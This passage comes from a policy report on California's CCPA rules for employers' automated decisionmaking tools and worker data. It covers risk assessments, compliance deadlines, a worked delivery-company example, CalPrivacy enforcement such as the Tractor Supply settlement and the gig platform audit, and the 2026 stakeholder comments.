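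Under section 7150, an employer also needs a risk assessment to use ADMT for a significant decision, to process sensitive personal information, or to infer traits from someone's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic or union office. It needs one, too, to process personal information that it intends to use to train ADMT for significant decisions or to train facial- or emotion-recognition technology. "Intends to use" includes permitting others to use the data this way, so employers need to know whether their vendors train products on worker data.

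Precise location is sensitive personal information, which means that a GPS tracker in a van can require an assessment even if the employer infers nothing about the driver. Section 7150(b)(2)(A) exempts routine personnel uses of sensitive data:

- paying workers;
- determining and storing employment authorization;
- administering benefits;
- providing reasonable accommodation required by law;
- reporting wages as required by law.

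The exemption covers employees and contractors but does not mention applicants. The employer must also use the data "solely and specifically" for these purposes. A fingerprint time clock used only for payroll might qualify, but an employer that also uses the clock to discipline people for lateness would have a weaker claim.

### What the assessment must contain

Under section 7152, the employer must identify:

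- its specific purpose, the categories of data and the minimum data it needs;
- how it will collect, use and disclose the data, how long it will keep it, roughly how many people are affected and what it tells them;
- for ADMT, the tool's logic, including its assumptions and limits, and how the employer will use the output;
- the benefits to the business, the people concerned and the public;
- the negative effects on privacy, which may include discrimination, lower pay based on profiling, and psychological harm;
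- the planned safeguards;
- whether it will go ahead, who supplied the information, and who approved the assessment and when.

The employer does not have to include the benefits and negative effects in the required report, because the California Privacy Protection Agency dropped the duty to document them to simplify implementation. An official who demands a report would therefore see the safeguards and the employer's decision, but not necessarily how the employer weighed benefits against harms. This makes it harder to check whether the employer took the risks seriously.

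Employees whose jobs involve the data processing must take part in the assessment. Employers can choose whether to consult the workers whose data they will process, or those workers' representatives.

### Deadlines

| When | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| From January 1, 2026 | Complete a risk assessment before starting any listed activity |
| January 1, 2027 | Meet the notice, opt-out and access duties for ADMT already in use; tools adopted later must comply whenever the employer uses them for significant decisions |
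| December 31, 2027 | Complete risk assessments for activities that began before 2026 and are continuing |
| April 1, 2028 | Submit information about assessments conducted in 2026 and 2027 |
| April 1 of each following year | Submit information about any assessments conducted in the previous year |
| At least every three years | Review each assessment and update it if necessary |
| Within 45 calendar days of a material change | Update the assessment |
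| Within 30 calendar days of a request | Give assessment reports to the agency or the Attorney General |

Employers must keep each assessment for five years or for as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer. The April submissions consist mainly of the number of assessments, the kinds of activity and data involved, and an executive's statement, under penalty of perjury, that the business conducted the assessments. The submissions do not include the assessments themselves.

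### Three tools at a delivery company

Suppose a parcel company covered by the CCPA employs its own drivers. Since 2024 it has used one program to reject applicants based on their résumés and another to assign shifts. In June 2026 it added a system that scores drivers' productivity from van locations and delivery scans, and dismisses any driver whose score stays below a set level for four weeks. Nobody reviews any of these decisions.

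All three tools are automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), so starting January 1, 2027, the company must give pre-use notices and answer requests for explanations. It had to complete a risk assessment for the score before launching it in June 2026, and it has until December 31, 2027 to complete assessments for the two older tools.

An employer that uses a résumé filter to make hiring decisions can refuse applicants' requests to opt out if the filter assesses only their ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer then does not have to offer an appeal, but a rejected applicant can ask how the filter reached its result.

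**The shift scheduler** assigns work to employees. The company can refuse opt-outs on similar conditions, and one notice can cover the scheduler's regular use. Drivers can ask for an explanation, but the company may respond with a summary of a year of schedules. If the company also used the scheduler's output to dismiss people, it could no longer refuse opt-outs under this exception, which requires that the tool be used solely to assign work. If the drivers were independent contractors, assigning their shifts would not trigger these duties.

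The productivity score triggers dismissals, so the company must offer drivers an opt-out or an appeal to a human. It will probably prefer the appeal, because drivers who expect low scores have the most reason to opt out. The risk assessment must cover both the automated dismissals and the inferences the company draws from tracking its drivers.

The score is no longer ADMT if the company sends every proposed dismissal to a depot manager who understands what the score measures, checks it against traffic, van breakdowns and the driver's own account, and can decide to keep the driver. The company then does not have to give a pre-use notice, offer an opt-out or appeal, or explain the score under section 7222. The driver keeps his ordinary right to request his personal information.

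The company would still need a risk assessment for the score, because it infers performance from systematic observation. Human review would have a larger effect on the résumé filter. If a recruiter properly reviewed each application, the ADMT duties wouldn't apply to the filter. In most cases it wouldn't need a risk assessment either, because it doesn't monitor anyone. If the depot manager approved 40 dismissals in ten minutes, the score would almost certainly still count as ADMT.

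### How employers are preparing

Most of the evidence on how employers are preparing is law-firm advice, which shows what they have been told to do but not how many have done it. Skadden (2025) advised companies to map their current and planned uses of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and identify activities that may require risk assessments. This inventory may be the hardest part of preparing, since departments can buy or switch on screening and scheduling tools without telling the legal team.

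Employers also need information from vendors. If a vendor trained ADMT on personal information and supplies it for significant decisions, Section 7153 requires the vendor to give its customers the facts it has that they need for their own risk assessments. Littler suggested that employers ask existing vendors for assessment templates, technical documentation and earlier audits, including bias audits. In separate guidance, it told employers to consider the cost of compliance when deciding whether to use ADMT for employment decisions at all.

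Littler's advice on vendors also pointed out that a tool's settings might allow human review, "thereby avoiding application of the ADMT regulations."

Added review could protect workers, because a manager who investigates before a dismissal can prevent a mistake that an appeal would correct only weeks later. In its responses to comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency said businesses could not "self-certify out" of the rules, and that analyzing a tool's output includes giving it the necessary time and resources. On that reading, an employer can avoid the ADMT duties only by paying for careful review.

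Critics who commented on the May 2025 revision warned that businesses could avoid the rules through minimal human involvement. They said businesses had already done this to get around New York City's law on hiring algorithms, and that people tend to over-rely on automated systems. Some asked the agency to require that reviewers have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The agency declined because it considered the existing text sufficient.

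Sham review would be hard to detect, because the rules do not require employers to record how long reviewers spend on a case or how often they overrule the software. Keeping those records anyway would help employers prove that their review is genuine.

### The civil rights rules

The California Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, in force since October 1, 2025, cover automated systems that facilitate human decisions as well as those that make decisions themselves. Adding a human reviewer therefore does not exempt a tool from the regulations.

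These regulations apply the Fair Employment and Housing Act to automated tools. The act prohibits employment discrimination based on race, disability, sex, age and other protected characteristics, as the California Civil Rights Council explained in its *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024). The regulations do not give workers a general right to opt out of a tool or have it explained. A worker who suffers discrimination can ultimately sue under the act, but she cannot sue under the CCPA over a missing pre-use notice.

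An employer can use the privacy rules' exceptions for hiring, work assignment and pay to refuse opt-outs only if its tool does not unlawfully discriminate. If a court found that the delivery company's résumé filter illegally screened out older applicants, the company would be liable for discrimination and would also lose its basis for refusing opt-outs.

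## Enforcement and new rulemaking on worker data, 2025 to 2026

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) issued its first decision involving worker data in September 2025, more than two years after the Attorney General's 2023 inquiry into large employers. In 2026, the agency began auditing gig platforms and asked workers and employers whether its rules on employee data should change. By November 2026, it had not proposed any changes to those rules.

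### The Tractor Supply decision

On September 26, 2025, the agency's board approved a $1.35 million settlement with Tractor Supply, a rural supplies retailer with more than 85 stores in California. The fine was the agency's largest up to then. Marmor and Shively (2025), two lawyers at Holland & Knight, noted that this was the first action to address a company's privacy disclosures to its workforce.

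The investigation of Tractor Supply began in 2024 with a complaint from a consumer in Placerville, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *In the Matter of Tractor Supply Company* (2025). Californians who applied for jobs on the company's careers page saw a privacy notice in a pop-up. Since the employee exemption expired, employers have had to tell applicants about their CCPA rights and how to use them. Orrick reported in *California Privacy Protection Agency issues record $1.35M fine to retailer* (2025) that Tractor Supply's notice did neither.

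Most of the case concerned customers, and only four of the 35 numbered paragraphs of factual findings deal with job applicants. The company's web form let customers ask it to stop selling their data, but had no effect on the advertising trackers on its site. The company also ignored opt-out signals from browsers until July 2024, left required terms out of vendor contracts, and went years without updating its privacy policy. The fine is a single sum, so the amount attributable to the applicant notice is unknown.

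The remedy went beyond correcting the violation. Tractor Supply had to email its updated privacy policies to all employees as well as job applicants, and tell them whom to contact with questions or requests. It also had to make sure staff who handle privacy requests knew the rules. An officer or director must certify the company's compliance each March, starting in 2026.

A missing notice on a public careers page is easy to prove, but if an employer leaves a productivity score out of its answer to an access request, the worker may never know the score exists, and the agency has no public page to check.

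CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists 11 more companies that the board acted against between then and the end of August 2026. Eight cases involved only the Delete Act, a separate law on data brokers. The board acted against Ford and PlayOn Sports, a youth sports media company, under the CCPA alone, and against LocateSmarter, a data broker, under both laws. Nothing in the list suggests that any of the cases concerned an employer's data about its own workers.

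### The gig platform audit

On July 21, 2026, the agency announced that its first formal privacy audit would examine app-based transportation, delivery and task services. CalPrivacy's *California Privacy Protection Agency Launches First Sectoral Audit, Targets Gig Economy Platforms* (2026) did not name the platforms. The audit covers customers as well as workers and focuses on whether people can find out what data a platform holds about them, how it uses the data and who receives it. Auditors will check whether platforms answer access requests completely and within 45 days.

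The legal basis is section 1798.199.40 of the Civil Code, which directs the agency to audit businesses' compliance with the CCPA. Executive director Tom Kemp said the audit responded to hundreds of complaints and to comments on earlier rules. He also plans announced and unannounced audits, according to Skadden's *CalPrivacy’s New Audits Division Launches Its First Sectoral Audit* (2026).

Gig companies use location, performance and other data to dispatch work, set earnings and suspend accounts. "You cannot contest a decision made by an algorithm without the underlying data," said Sabrina Ross, the agency's chief privacy auditor. If a platform closes a driver's account, she could use an access request to get her trip records and ratings. Those may not be enough to contest the closure, because the right to know does not require the platform to explain or reconsider its decision.

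Workers' access to their data matters especially for dispatch, because the final rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) do not require a platform to explain how its software assigns trips to independent contractors. The rules do cover contractors' pay and suspension, but when the audit began, they did not yet bind platforms that were already using such tools. Pillsbury, a law firm, noted that the agency did not announce a broader audit covering its requirements for algorithmic decisions.

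The agency intends to agree on fixes with the platforms and publish a report on trends in the sector, but it gave no date for the report. The board papers listed in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *November 5* (2026) include no audit results.

### The questions of April 2026

CalPrivacy's *Rulemaking Priorities* (2025), a staff presentation to the board that November, recommended four topics for possible new rules: employee data, notices, obstacles to exercising privacy rights, and browser opt-out signals. In *Regulations Update* (2026), Laird, the agency's general counsel, told the board in February to expect initial recommendations in the second half of the year.

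The agency issued CalPrivacy's *Invitation for Preliminary Comments* on April 20, 2026, and accepted responses until May 20. For its questions about employee data, "employee" included former employees and independent contractors. It asked workers and job applicants:

- what they expected or feared from employers' use of their data;
- whether they had received privacy notices, at what stage of employment, and what had helped them;
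- whether they had exercised their CCPA rights, and what difficulties they had met.

It asked businesses what made it hard to give workers notices and handle their requests, and how they checked that vendors complied with the law. It ended by asking for other suggestions about hiring, working and leaving a job. None of the questions specifically addressed automated decisions or monitoring, which had dominated the previous rulemaking.

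The agency said it was still exploring whether rule changes were necessary, and that the invitation did not reflect any decision. If it proposed regulations, it would hold a formal comment period.

### What workers' advocates and employers asked for

*Notices & Disclosures Recommendations for Board Consideration*, by Zhao and Shaikh, reports that the agency received more than 20 written comments on notices and employee data, totaling over 150 pages. The agency published letters in *Preliminary Comment* (2026).

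The California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, the California Nurses Association, TechEquity and the UC Berkeley Labor Center sent a short joint letter saying their priorities had not changed and referring the agency to the labor coalition's two main letters of 2025. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, made more detailed proposals about notices and sensitive data.

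The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted the agency to hold off on new rules while businesses adapted to the 2025 rules. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) accepted that employees have legitimate privacy interests, but objected to giving them rights designed for customers. It noted that of the 22 states with comprehensive consumer privacy laws, only California treats employees as consumers.

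| Subject | Workers' advocates | Employers' groups |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of ADMT | Unions: broaden it. CDT: include tools that assist human decisions | CalChamber: exclude scheduling, workload, safety and productivity tools unless they directly affect a major employment decision |
| After an automated decision | Unions: notify the worker and let her challenge the decision | CalChamber: limit disclosures and opt-outs to decisions that materially change the terms of employment |
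| Privacy notices | CDT: describe worker data, and its uses, separately from customer data | CalChamber and TechNet: existing notices are sufficient |
| Sensitive data | CDT: require a risk assessment when stadium employers pass workers' data to an outside event organizer | BSA: exempt routine uses, including network security and fraud detection, from risk assessments |

CDT's proposal on sensitive data came from a dispute over the 2026 World Cup. According to a union complaint that CDT cited, workers at SoFi Stadium had to give FIFA, soccer's governing body, their Social Security numbers, addresses, nationality and country of birth for background checks. FIFA is a nonprofit, so the CCPA probably does not cover it. CDT wanted the workers' employers to limit by contract how FIFA could use the data. Without such a limit, a worker who objects has little choice but to give up the shifts.

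### The dispute over access requests

Businesses objected most strongly to the right of access. BSA said companies routinely receive requests that serve as discovery before a lawsuit. ZoomInfo, which sells business contact data, said a broad request could require an employer to review hundreds of thousands of emails, messages and documents and remove other people's information from them. It wanted employers to be able to make workers specify which data, systems or dates they wanted.

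Neither BSA nor ZoomInfo gave figures for how many requests employers receive or what they cost to answer. A request from a manager who has used a company's email system for ten years could plausibly be a burden to answer. That is less plausible for the Fresno packer, whose data is probably mostly in scheduling, payroll and scanner systems.

BSA and CalChamber pointed to section 1198.5 of the Labor Code, which already lets employees inspect their personnel records. BSA said the section excludes investigation files and letters of reference, and that the right lapses once the employee files a lawsuit over a personnel matter. CalChamber wanted to limit CCPA requests to personnel records, and BSA wanted employers to be able to refuse CCPA requests for personnel files and internal investigations. If the agency adopted both proposals, workers would have little left of their right of access under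 the CCPA.

CalChamber's proposal alone could exclude scanner logs, location histories and software-generated scores, unless they counted as personnel records. It would also be a problem for gig workers, because section 1198.5 gives employees the right to inspect records, while the agency is auditing how platforms respond to independent contractors.

The arguments for narrower limits are better. An employer that releases a witness's statement during a harassment investigation may expose the witness to retaliation. CalChamber also wanted the 45-day response period to start only after an employer had verified a former employee's identity, since former employees can no longer log in to company systems. The California Bankers Association asked for minimum standards for this verification and for clear guidance on whether workers can obtain investigation reports. Such rules could settle uncertainties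 without removing whole categories of worker data from the law.

An anonymous California resident described making an access request as a worker or job applicant. The employer took about 90 days to answer and supplied only routine employment records and data the person had provided. The answer contained no inferences and did not say whether the employer had withheld anything. The commenter wanted employers to list each item they withhold and explain why.

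An anonymous records manager at a financial company said staff there often handle requests by hand and each department searches only its own source systems, so answers may leave out copies of the data in analytics systems elsewhere. These are only two accounts, and neither names a company. But both describe incomplete answers, a problem that employers' complaints about excessive disclosure do not address. The gig audit should show whether it is common in at least one sector.

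### Payroll data and the limits of consent

A separate disagreement concerned companies that collect payroll records and sell proof of income or employment to lenders, landlords and other employers. Robert Mather, the founder of an employment verification company, wrote that workers often do not know their data goes to these databases, and that many of their employers do not know either. He cited Equifax's database, The Work Number, which held 813 million records at the end of 2025, of which 209 million were active. In a federal antitrust case, Equifax admitted that it pays some data providers a share of revenue when a client's query matches their data.

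Mather wanted notices to name these databases and disclose such payments, and wanted workers to be able to approve or block each release of their data. He has a commercial interest in changing the market, but the record count and the admission come from Equifax. The National Payroll Reporting Consortium, whose members process pay for about 48% of the US workforce, preferred notices that give categories of recipients, because lists of names quickly become outdated. It also opposed making payroll companies answer workers' requests directly. Mather's argument for naming the databases is stronger, because a worker who reads only that her employer shares data with "service providers" is unlikely to guess that a lender could buy her pay history.

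Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, doubted that better notices would help much. Commenting on notices in general, he argued that hardly anyone reads them and that most consent to data use is fictional. He proposed that companies have a duty of loyalty to the people whose data they hold, and that consent be invalid when it exposes people to unreasonable risk. His argument is especially strong for workers, who can lose their jobs if they refuse an employer's terms. The UC Berkeley Labor Center, the other academic commenter, instead supported the unions' requests for specific rights over automated decisions.

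The agency could not grant all of these requests by regulation, because state law requires its rules to be within its authority and consistent with the statute. CalChamber wanted it to exclude former employees, and family members enrolled in workplace benefits, from the definition of "consumer". But the statute sets that definition, so the change would almost certainly need legislation. Solove's duty of loyalty might also need legislation.

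### SB 7 and the bills that followed

Labor had also pursued its demands in the legislature. SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required employers to notify workers before and after using automated systems for employment decisions, and barred them from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In his veto message, he criticized its notice requirements as unfocused and said the state should assess the agency's newly completed regulations before enacting new laws on the subject.

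The agency's rules only partly substituted for the bill, since they require no notice after an adverse decision and still allow fully automated dismissals. No one could assess the rules quickly, because their main duties would not apply to employers already using ADMT until 2027.

Business groups told the agency in 2025 to leave these questions to the legislature and the governor. The governor then cited the agency's rules as a reason for vetoing the legislature's bill, and in 2026 CalChamber and TechNet also asked the agency to wait. Their point about compliance costs is reasonable, but all this deference leaves workers waiting for protections that neither the agency nor the legislature has rejected on principle.

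When BSA wrote to the agency on May 20, 2026, the legislature was considering two more bills on automated decisions at work, AB 1898 and SB 947. BSA warned that new laws, added to the privacy and civil rights regulations, could leave employers with three or more sets of rules for the same tools.

Federal law could also override the agency's rules. CalPrivacy's *Legislation Update and Agency Proposals* (2025) mentions a trip to Washington in November 2025, partly to oppose efforts to preempt state laws on privacy and automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT).

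### What staff told the board in November 2026

At its November 5-6, 2026 meeting, the board voted unanimously to begin formal rulemaking on browser opt-out signals and on how businesses report the requests they receive, according to Pillsbury's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*. Staff also presented recommendations on notices and on making privacy rights easier to use. Employee data was the only one of the four topics from November 2025 without its own presentation or proposal.

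In their presentation, Zhao and Shaikh acknowledged that the comments covered both notices and employment data, but they summarized only those on notices. None of their recommendations was specific to workers. The presentation did not explain whether staff had rejected the requests about employee data or had not yet considered them.

Some of the recommendations could still help workers, because the rules on privacy policies also apply to employers. Staff proposed a short summary at the top of each policy, with easy access to the forms for making requests. They also wanted businesses to publish their previous policy, and they proposed guidance stating that a promise to keep data "as long as necessary" is not enough. An employer might then have to tell the Fresno packer how many months it keeps her scanner records, but it would have no new duty to tell her how it uses them to judge her work.
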